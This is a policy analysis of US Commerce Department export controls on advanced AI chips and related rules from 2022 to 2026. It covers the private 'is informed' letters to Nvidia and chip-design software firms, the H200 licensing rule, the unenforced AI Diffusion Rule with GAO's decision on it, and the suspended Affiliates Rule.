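The EAR contain several provisions for such letters, each tied to a particular risk. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, BIS may require a license when it sees "an unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military user in China, Russia or one of five other countries. A parallel provision, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, covers the risk that an item will go into a supercomputer or an advanced chip factory. Only the deputy assistant secretary for export administration can give notice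 or direct someone else to give it. The notice can be oral, as long as a signed letter follows within two working days.

These provisions let BIS require a license without proving what an exporter knew. Without a letter, a company selling a chip below the published limits needs a license only if it knows, or has good reason to know, that the chip is going to a forbidden use, but after a letter it needs one regardless. Its application will usually face a presumption of denial, meaning officials will refuse it unless there is a strong enough case for approval, and almost no license exceptions apply.

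BIS doesn't have to publish its letters. The public usually learns of one from a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because companies listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors about events that matter to their business. A letter that threatens billions in sales therefore becomes public within days, while one that costs little, or goes to a private company, may never become public. As a result, outsiders can't tell how often BIS sends letters. In September 2022 the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) told clients that BIS rarely sent them. A year later the trade lawyer Nancy Fischer said she was seeing "more and more" of them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

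### August 2022: the A100 and H100

On August 26, 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, "effective immediately", to export the A100 and the coming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The requirement also covered any system containing the chips, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* (2022) reported that Nvidia had about $400 million of Chinese orders booked for that quarter. The government's stated reason was the risk of a "military end use" or "military end user" in China. This repeats the regulation's legal test almost word for word and does not explain why officials had judged the risk unacceptable.

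Nvidia made the letter public on August 31, and the government soon had to soften it. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022), officials authorized the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100, as well as shipments to support American users of the A100 until March 2023. They also let Nvidia keep handling orders through Hong Kong. The original letter had evidently blocked work that Nvidia did in China for customers elsewhere, which was not its purpose. BIS could have learned this from Nvidia beforehand, but only by revealing its plans.

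The published chip limit took effect on October 21, so the letter stopped Nvidia's sales 56 days earlier than the rule alone would have. From then on, every exporter faced the limit and could read BIS's reasons for it.

### April 2025: the H20

BIS restricted the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit just under the 2023 limits, by private letter. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license for China, and five days later it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". The letter also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The published limits for processors counted neither. According to Nvidia's (2025) filing of April 15, the government imposed the requirement because of the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD, Nvidia's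 main American rival, disclosed that its MI308 chip needed a license too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The Commerce Department confirmed the restriction only after Nvidia's filing.

There was some evidence for the supercomputer risk. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quoted a group saying that the Chinese company Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the existing supercomputer controls. If so, a published rule already prohibited that use, and BIS wrote the letter because it could not enforce the rule sale by sale. It is less clear that the supercomputer provision applies, because it refers to exports "to a certain end-user" and the restriction on Nvidia covered a whole country. Outsiders can't tell which provision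 BIS relied on without seeing the letter.

Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments, but it reported a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter ending April 27 (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the letter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the company complained that it had received no grace period to sell its inventory and that the H20 had no market outside China. The second claim was too strong, because Nvidia sold some H20s elsewhere in the following quarter.

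The letter was effective because it gave no grace period. Nvidia had sold about $64 million of H20s a day that quarter until April 9. The $2.5 billion it could not ship would have gone out in the remaining 18 days, at about $139 million a day. Companies often ship more at the end of a quarter, but the higher rate is also consistent with buyers rushing to stock up, as they did in December 2024 when BIS gave four weeks' notice of controls on high-bandwidth memory.

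### May 2025: chip-design software

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out billions of transistors and checks that the result will work. A few American companies dominate the market. In May 2025 BIS told EDA companies that they needed licenses for sales to China. Synopsys announced on May 29 that it had received a letter from BIS. By July 3 BIS had withdrawn the requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, this came after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

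The danger that Chinese engineers might design military chips with American software cannot have changed in five weeks. BIS either gave up a control it thought necessary in order to get magnets, or had imposed the control partly to have something to trade. Sales of this software did pose a real security problem. In the month BIS withdrew the letters, Cadence, another American EDA company, pleaded guilty to selling design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021, when the university was on the Entity List for its supercomputing work. But those sales went to a named military buyer, and an existing rule already covered them.

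| Letter | When the company heard | When the public heard | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A100 and H100 | August 26, 2022 | August 31, from Nvidia | A published limit for every exporter, in force 56 days after the letter |
| Nvidia's H20 (AMD's MI308 also restricted) | April 9, 2025 | April 15, from Nvidia | No matching published rule; licenses about four months later |
| EDA software | May 2025 | By May 29, from Synopsys and the press | Withdrawn by July 3 |

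### Fifteen percent of sales

In July 2025 Nvidia and AMD prepared to resume sales to China, and in August the government licensed the sales. President Trump's administration said it would take 15 percent of the proceeds. BIS could approve licenses one by one, so it didn't need to change any rule to allow the sales, and it published no terms. In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said of the 15 percent share that the government had still "not published a regulation codifying such requirement", according to Fortune (2025).

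The Congressional Research Service pointed out two legal problems with the arrangement. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, and ECRA forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering or issuing an export license. Nobody was well placed to sue, since the companies that would pay wanted the licenses. Some former officials objected that the government was trading security decisions for money or trade concessions, which it had refused to do when China asked in the past.

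The arrangement raised almost nothing. The Chinese government said the H20 might pose a security risk and urged companies to avoid it. Nvidia's annual report (2026) put revenue from the August licenses at about $60 million, little more than 1 percent of its H20 sales in the ten weeks before the April letter. The US government's 15 percent share would have been about $9 million.

### The January 2026 rule

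The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. It has the same computing score as the H100, about 15,800 in total processing performance (TPP), and faster memory. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers and wanted 25 percent for the government. This time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule, which took effect on January 15. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in which officials start without a presumption either way.

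A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the limits are close to the AMD chip's specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
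| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

The new ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which chips for data centers start to need a license. It applies only to the review of applications, so the H200 still needs a license. Each application must include nine certifications, and these are the main ones:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and chip factories will not divert capacity from them.
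- Exports of the chip to China and Macau will add up to no more than half of what American customers have received since it went on sale.
- The buyer is not a military user and is not on the Entity List.
- The buyer will screen anyone who rents the chips' computing power, and the applicant will list the renters in China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment.

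The cap on volume ends the approach Nvidia took with the H20, because a chip made only for China has no American sales to count against and its allowance would be zero. The condition on factories is harder to check. TSMC makes the H200 on a process close to the one it uses for newer Nvidia chips, so almost any new production takes up capacity that could serve American buyers. In January John Moolenaar, the chair of the House China committee, wrote to Commerce that a worldwide memory shortage might also make the supply conditions hard to meet.

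BIS estimated that the change would add 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or 17 minutes per application. That is far too little time for an exporter to document its worldwide supply, its customer's security and its customer's customers. BIS also wrote in the rule's summary that a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the regulatory text does not include that cutoff.

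The rule also gave the government a way to collect its share of the sales. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. To qualify, a chip must enter the United States, pass testing at the laboratory and leave again for China. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, one around the H200 and the other around the MI325X. Most chips for use in the United States are exempt, and exporters cannot claim the tariff back when the chips leave. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that in practice the tariff seems to apply to chips on their way to China. The government therefore gets its share as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows.

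In a press release by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), its head, Kessler, defended the policy, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep building on American hardware and software, but this can happen only if China's government lets them buy the chips.

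### What Chinese companies received

In February 2026 the US government gave Nvidia its first license, which covered small amounts for specific customers. Five months later Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August the Chinese government let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), the American licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

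Under the January rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Singapore or Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, but its application for one in Shanghai gets case-by-case review. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so it was probably the obvious place to put the chips outside the mainland. In November, Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cited Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for the Chinese government to let them in. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

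On November 17 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25 and was "no longer shipping" them. She gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers the whole chip family, not the H200 alone. Even if all of it came from H200s, the Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips would imply a price of $4,000 each, a fraction of the normal price. Either that figure is too high, or Nvidia has not yet counted most of those chips as sales. The day before Kress spoke, the administration had moved to tighten the rules on remote access to chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls.

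Chinese import policy limited H200 sales more than the American conditions did. But the effect of those conditions depends on how officials apply them, and BIS doesn't publish individual licenses. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. If that is true, case-by-case review was less careful than the rule suggests.

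### When a letter is the right tool

Letters are most useful for preventing stockpiling. The H20 restriction gave buyers no time to react, and BIS has no other instrument that could have done the same as quickly. A letter can also restrict a single product, so BIS could have used one against the A800 long before it revised the chip rule. But once a company discloses a letter, it warns buyers of similar goods. Nvidia's August 2022 filing gave them a little over five weeks' notice that a wider rule might be coming.

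Companies object most to unequal treatment. Fischer said that BIS doesn't always write to a recipient's competitors, so a company may lose its Chinese customers to a rival selling a similar product. This complaint is weak for the H20, since AMD faced the same restriction, but stronger for the 2026 letters about the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, because outsiders could not tell which American suppliers had received one. The Semiconductor Industry Association has also objected to the letters.

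Secrecy and easy reversal do more harm in the long run. BIS has to give its reasons when it publishes a rule, and anyone can later check whether those reasons still hold. It gave the public no reasons when it imposed or lifted the controls on the H20 and the design software. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion because of a restriction that the government relaxed four months later. An investor or a Chinese buyer could reasonably conclude that the next letter might also be negotiable.

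The 2022 letter avoided most of this because BIS replaced it with a published rule within two months. Two months is a sensible limit for such letters. Urgency no longer justifies a letter once BIS has had time to draft a rule, and BIS had a rule in force only 38 days after the president's H200 announcement.

### What Congress gets to see

The president must notify two congressional committees before changes to the EAR. A letter doesn't change that text, so the duty doesn't seem to apply, and Congress may learn of a letter from a public company filing, as everyone else does.

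In August 2025 Congress passed Public Law 119-34, which requires BIS to report to Congress every year on licensing and end-use checks. The report covers only applications to supply companies that are on the Entity List or the Military End-User List and are in countries under a US arms embargo. The January 2026 rule requires an exporter to certify that its buyer is on neither list, so the H200 licenses fall outside the report. The law doesn't require BIS to report its letters either. BIS used to publish annual reports on trade with China, but the Congressional Research Service noted in September 2025 that BIS had issued none since 2022.

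A Senate amendment from 2025 would have made exporters of advanced chips certify that American buyers had been given first refusal and that no American orders were waiting. BIS wrote a looser version of this requirement into the January rule. Later that month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill by its chairman, Brian Mast, that would require a certification to Congress 30 days before BIS approved a license to send advanced AI chips to China or several other countries. Congress would then learn of each H200 sale in advance, but BIS could still restrict a chip by letter without telling Congress.

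## The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 and never enforced

BIS has also set aside a whole published rule without telling Congress. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, it announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have extended US license requirements for advanced chips, which already covered China and some 40 other countries, to the entire world. It stayed in the EAR for another 18 months, so the published regulations still included license requirements that BIS had said it would not enforce.

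### A license for the whole world

BIS had designed its earlier chip controls to keep even small numbers of chips out of China. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) dealt with large numbers of chips in other countries, where someone could use them to train a leading AI model or pass them on to China. BIS again cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Its 2023 license requirement for such sales relied on the exporter to notice that the buyer had a Chinese parent. A worldwide license requirement would have let BIS check the buyer too.

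The requirement covered chips in the upper tier of the 2023 limits and servers built around them. For the first time it also covered the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. BIS sorted destinations into three groups:

| Destination | Chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten EU countries | No license if the buyer certifies that it will follow certain conditions | No license if the recipient takes security measures |
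| All other countries, including India, Switzerland and 17 EU members | Presumption of approval until the country reaches its cap, then refusal | Presumption of denial, unless the recipient has its headquarters in a partner country |
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial, as before | Presumption of denial |

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP). Each country in the middle group could receive up to 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same estimate. A government could double its cap by giving Washington security assurances. Any buyer could also get 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

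Data center operators that passed a government review had separate allowances. One kind of approval let a company hold up to 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in a country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep such companies' clusters about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. American cloud companies could get a broader approval to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country.

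Because the caps counted computing power, they would not have loosened as chips improved. The same 790 million TPP would have covered only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. But BIS had to guess three years ahead how fast training clusters would grow.

Unlike the rule's limits on chips, its control on model weights could narrow without a new rule. It applied to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but it exempted published models and any closed model less capable than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weaker weights when they could download better ones. If a company anywhere had released a stronger open model, closed models less capable than that one would have become exempt.

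### The last week of an administration

The Office of the Federal Register posted the rule for public inspection on January 10, 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule took effect on January 13 and was published on January 15, five days before President Trump took office. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, 120 days after publication, and had a year to meet some of the security conditions. Comments were also due on May 15.

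BIS said it delayed compliance to give companies time to study the rule and comment, because ECRA calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and this one put new duties on a fast-moving industry worldwide. It did not explain why it issued an interim final rule instead of a proposal, beyond citing its exemption from advance comment. Its usual reason for skipping a proposal, preventing stockpiling, does not fit a rule with four months' warning. BIS wrote that exports would count against the caps from January 13, but it planned to track the caps through license applications, and sales to many of the capped countries needed no license before May 15.

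The coming change of administration probably better explains why BIS chose an interim final rule over a proposal. The next administration could have let a proposal lapse by doing nothing, but an interim final rule stays on the books until another rule removes it. BIS never gave this as its motive. It said it had spent the past year studying the question with other agencies, so the timing may simply reflect when that work ended. The 120-day delay also left the new officials to decide whether to enforce the rule.

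The text shows signs of hurry. BIS gave three different paragraph numbers for its policy on reviewing applications to export model weights. In its explanation of the rule, it offered the 26.9 million TPP allowance to every country outside the embargoed group, but it left that allowance off the list of license exceptions available for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. The stricter passage would probably have prevailed, and buyers in those countries would have lost an allowance that BIS apparently meant to give them.

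### Objections and a press release

Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits could push countries to buy AI technology from China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI. The European Commission said that all EU countries should be able to buy the chips without limits. Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft had sales at stake, but the Commission had a good point, because the EU is a single market and the rule placed limits on 17 of its members but not the other ten. Some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls With Significant New*.

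BIS received 67 comments on the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2025), compared with 43 on the October 2022 rule. It can hardly have weighed them all before deciding to rescind the rule, because it announced that decision two days before comments were due. Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS said it would publish a notice formalizing the rescission and issue a replacement later, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance On Advanced Computing Integrated* (2025).

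On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American rules (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding Advanced*). BIS thus loosened its policy toward most of the world and tightened it toward Chinese chips without amending the EAR. It kept enforcing the Biden administration's rule on due diligence by contract chipmakers, published one day after the Diffusion Rule (Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026)).

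### Complying with a rule that nobody enforced

From May 15, 2025, a company shipping H100s to Poland needed a license or license exception under the printed rule but neither under BIS's press release. Companies could reasonably follow the press release, but at some risk. Pillsbury advised exporters a year later to keep checking their sales against the rule, because the government has five years to pursue a violation. A sale in June 2025 would stay open to penalties until June 2030, more than a year into the next presidential term. A company could argue that it had relied on BIS's announcement, though Pillsbury qualified this defense with "arguably". Buyers also faced some risk, because the EAR forbid people to use or service goods they know were exported illegally.

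It was also unclear which of the rule's permissions remained. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to users of the government's export filing system, described the system's code for the small-order allowance. In late August 2026, the unofficial copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still included an instruction for license applicants to calculate TPP separately for each country with a cap, although BIS was not applying the caps.

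The worst confusion was over the 2023 license requirement for companies with Chinese parents, wherever they operate. This was the control that most directly stopped Chinese companies from buying chips abroad. BIS had moved it into the Diffusion Rule's new worldwide paragraph, and when BIS stopped enforcing the new requirements, some exporters could not tell whether the old one still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Mondaq's alert had told clients in May 2025 that the older controls remained, so careful lawyers could work it out. BIS could have settled the matter with one sentence in its press release, but did not confirm that the requirement still applied until May 31, 2026, 383 days later.

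BIS tried to replace the rule. It sent a draft to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it by March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits for global AI chip* reported that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. Commerce had said the week before that it would not return to the Biden framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous". Yet the draft had much in common with that framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*, it would have offered quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and for 200,000 or more in one country it would have required security assurances between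 governments and investment in American AI infrastructure. The draft relied more on case-by-case negotiation, while the Diffusion Rule had published its caps in advance.

BIS removed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in its rule on remote access to chips. The new rule eliminated the worldwide license, the control on weights and the small-order allowance, along with a data center authorization that BIS had created in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). BIS wrote that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

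BIS removed the Diffusion Rule 555 days after the press release. It could surely have done so within a few months, since it took only 38 days to turn the president's H200 announcement into a binding rule. Restoring the 2023 wording would have been fiddly but not hard. BIS evidently preferred to wait for a replacement, which was repeatedly delayed.

### GAO's decision on the press release

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to pass a resolution disapproving the rule, which takes effect only if the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto.

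GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the rescission planned in the press release was not yet open to review, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to carry it out. But it found that the press release's refusal to enforce was a rule, because it announced a new policy that would apply to every exporter from then on.

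Commerce had argued that the press release was only the first step in a rulemaking and that it told the public how the agency would use its discretion. GAO replied that the order to staff was definitive, with no draft or comment period. Commerce also cited earlier decisions in which GAO had exempted changes in enforcement, including the Justice Department's 2018 policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally. GAO said that policy had left people's legal duties unchanged. GAO also discussed a 2023 policy under which the Education Department held off on penalties for missed student loan payments, but interest kept accruing and the payments remained due.

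The distinction GAO drew between the Education and Commerce cases is finer than it suggested, since the duties in the Diffusion Rule also remained in law. A better reason for the distinction is that Education meant to resume normal enforcement after a year, whereas Commerce was acting as if its rule were already gone. Commerce had also weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling it an internal matter.

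The decision changed little for exporters. When Pillsbury wrote about it, Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress, and GAO cannot force an agency to do so. The Congressional Record (2026) for May 18 printed the decision at Warren's request. Under Senate practice, printing such a decision can start the period for a disapproval vote. But a resolution would have gone to the president whose officials had announced the policy. If enacted, it would have canceled the promise not to enforce the rule and barred BIS from making substantially the same promise again.

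Under GAO's reading, an announcement that suspends a rule for everyone must go to Congress, as a new rule would. This reading matters more for later cases. ECRA already lets BIS skip public comment and avoid most lawsuits, so notice to Congress is one of the few outside checks left. BIS could avoid that check too if it could suspend any rule by press release. "Is informed" letters probably remain outside the Congressional Review Act, which exempts rules addressed to a particular company.

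### Process and policy

The rule's defenders have a strong case on diversion, because Chinese companies were buying chips through third countries and exporters alone could not reliably catch them. The Trump administration came to accept part of this argument. Its November 2026 rule requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion there. The administration did not accept that Switzerland or Poland needed a cap, and the evidence BIS published in 2025 did not single out either country.

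Defenders can also say that the rule was unusually open to comment by BIS standards. Companies had 120 days to object before they had to comply, while parts of the October 2022 rule took effect before it was published in the Federal Register.

Critics are right that the rule was complicated. An exporter had to know the buyer's location, headquarters and parent, how much it had bought that year, how much of its country's cap was left, and whether it held one of two kinds of approval. BIS expected only 800 additional filings, which seems far too few for a rule that covered most of the world. Critics are also right that BIS acted without allied agreement. Its account of the drafting describes a year of consultation inside the US government and none with the countries it was about to cap.

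Most of the objections in spring 2025 were about the policy itself. Nvidia, AMD and the European Commission opposed limits on sales to friendly countries, and would have opposed the same limits in a proposed rule. A slower process might have fixed the paragraph numbers and moved a few countries into the first group, but it would not have settled whether the United States should ration chips to countries it trusts fairly well, or whether rationing would push those countries to buy from Huawei.

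The two administrations made opposite procedural mistakes. If the Biden administration had issued a proposed rule, companies could have commented by the same date, and the next administration could have dropped it with no text left in the EAR. The Trump administration could have published a formal stay of a few pages, as it later did for its rule on affiliates of listed companies. Exporters would have had a legal text to rely on, and BIS would have had to state which requirements it was suspending.

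## The Affiliates Rule, suspended after six weeks

In 2025, BIS shelved a second rule, the Affiliates Rule, this time with a formal stay. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed organizations, and it took effect on September 29. BIS suspended it 42 days later as part of a trade truce with China, and in November 2026 extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

### The unlisted subsidiary

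Before the rule, the restrictions on a listed company covered its branches in the same country but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could set up a new firm under another name to buy what the parent could not. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, which could buy without a license unless BIS had listed it too or there was information that the goods were meant for the parent. BIS had been adding such affiliates to the list in successive rules, but the parents could keep registering new ones.

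BIS modeled the Affiliates Rule on the Treasury Department's sanctions, which have long covered any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties. Under the rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold at least 50 percent of it, directly or through other companies. Owners count if they are on the Entity List, a separate list of military buyers, or certain parts of Treasury's sanctions list.

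The rule applies based on ownership rather than control, so it would not have covered Honor, Huawei's former phone business, unless listed parties owned at least half of it after the sale.

### Counting to 50 percent

BIS illustrated the rule with hypothetical companies. Company A is on the Entity List, and exporters need a license to send it anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Company B is also listed, but exporters need a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, and officials review applications case by case. A owns 35 percent of Company C, and B owns 15 percent. Their combined 50 percent is enough for the rule to cover C, and A's stricter terms apply. The same terms would apply if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35 percent.

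Company C owns half of Company D. Because C now faces restrictions itself, its whole 50 percent stake counts, and D faces them too. This is true even though multiplying the stakes down the chain gives A only 17.5 percent of D and B 7.5 percent, or 25 percent together.

The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies, miscalculated ownership in its comment to BIS. Its example was a customer in which one listed company holds 30 percent and another holds 25 percent, with a third listed company owning half of the second. The council counted only half of the 25 percent, for a total of 42.5 percent. BIS counts the 25 percent in full, which brings the total to 55 percent, so the exporter needs a license. An exporter's sales staff could make the same mistake.

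| Who owns the foreign customer | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Two listed companies, with 35 and 15 percent | Restrictions apply, on the stricter owner's terms |
| An unlisted company that faces restrictions because of its own owners, with 50 percent | Restrictions apply |
| Two unrelated listed companies, with 30 percent each | Restrictions apply, though neither has a majority |
| One listed company, with 49 percent and special rights that give it control | No automatic restrictions, but the exporter must check further |
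| A listed company whose share the exporter cannot establish | License needed, unless an exception applies |

An exporter therefore has to find out who owns each foreign customer, who owns those owners, and whether any of them is on one of the three lists. If it knows of a listed owner but not the percentage, it must apply for a license, name the owner and explain how it tried to find the figure. BIS calls this Red Flag 29. Liability is strict, so a company that misses a hidden owner has broken the rule even if it suspected nothing, although BIS considers what the company knew when it sets the penalty. BIS did not make clear how hard a company has to look. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* expresses only a hope that BIS would accept the results of a public internet search from small exporters.

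### Forty-two days in force

BIS put the rule into effect without first proposing it, one day before the Federal Register published it, and took comments until October 29. It classified the rule as not "significant" under the executive order that governs White House review. The US-China Business Council cited an estimate that the rule newly covered more than 20,000 companies in China alone, when the whole Entity List had a little over 3,000 names.

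A temporary license let exporters keep selling to newly covered companies in allied countries, and to joint ventures with American or allied partners. BIS gave two expiry dates for it in the same document, November 28 and December 1.

On October 9, ten days after the rule took effect, China's commerce ministry announced new export controls on rare earths (metals used in strong magnets and other products), lithium batteries and superhard materials. A ministry spokesman presented them as a response to both diversion and the American rule, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). Some of the controls applied to goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology. China also adopted its own 50 percent ownership rule, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*.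 The United States responded by announcing 100 percent tariffs and controls on key software, according to Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025).

Presidents Trump and Xi reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. Squire Patton Boggs (2025) describes the one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule as an exchange for China's suspension of its October controls. The White House announced the US suspension in a fact sheet on November 1 (Paul, Weiss, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) stayed the rule from November 10 and set it to return automatically a year later.

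In September, BIS and four other departments determined that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security. In November, BIS restored that standard for a year without withdrawing the finding.

Accounts differ on whether BIS staff warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, which carries a Bloomberg report, cites people familiar with the matter who said that career staff had warned him. Another person, familiar with the bureau's operations, called this a misrepresentation and disputed that there had been a warning. All of them spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, BIS knew about the difficulty, because it wrote in the rule itself that checking ownership could take more time and money than checking names, especially where ownership records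 are not public.

### Comments that BIS set aside

In both stays, BIS put off addressing the public comments until "future, subsequent rulemakings". This was reasonable the first time, since the comment period had closed only 12 days before the stay took effect. By the second stay, BIS had been holding the comments for a year, during which the rule applied to nobody. It would have been a good time to revise the text, but BIS neither withdrew nor changed the rule, as the law firm Dechert observes in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

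The National Foreign Trade Council (2025), another business group, asked BIS to publish a list of companies it already knew to be covered. BIS had said in the rule that it might offer such guidance. BIS has investigators and non-public information that exporters lack, and even a partial list would save thousands of companies from repeating the same search. Listed companies could shift their buying to subsidiaries not on the list, but the 50 percent test would still apply to them.

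The US-China Business Council wanted an exemption for civilian hospitals. Some Chinese hospitals have military designations, and the council reported that exporters unable to work out who owned them were holding back supplies ranging from MRI machines to basic reagents.

The National Foreign Trade Council also objected that subsidiaries would inherit their parents' Footnote 5 designation, which BIS gives to certain companies linked to advanced chips. License applications to supply a subsidiary with no part in chipmaking would face a presumption of denial, and foreign-made goods sold to it could fall under American rules. This is a fair objection to the drafting, though a parent could also easily order chipmaking equipment through a subsidiary in an unrelated business.

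### What the changes cost

Nobody has published a measurement of what the rule and its suspensions have cost. BIS estimated that the rule would add 245 license applications a year, at about half an hour each, and 35 exclusion requests, at 15 hours each, or roughly 645 hours for all exporters together. That total leaves out the time exporters spend finding out who owns their customers. If each member of the US-China Business Council spent half a day on this, their combined time would exceed BIS's total.

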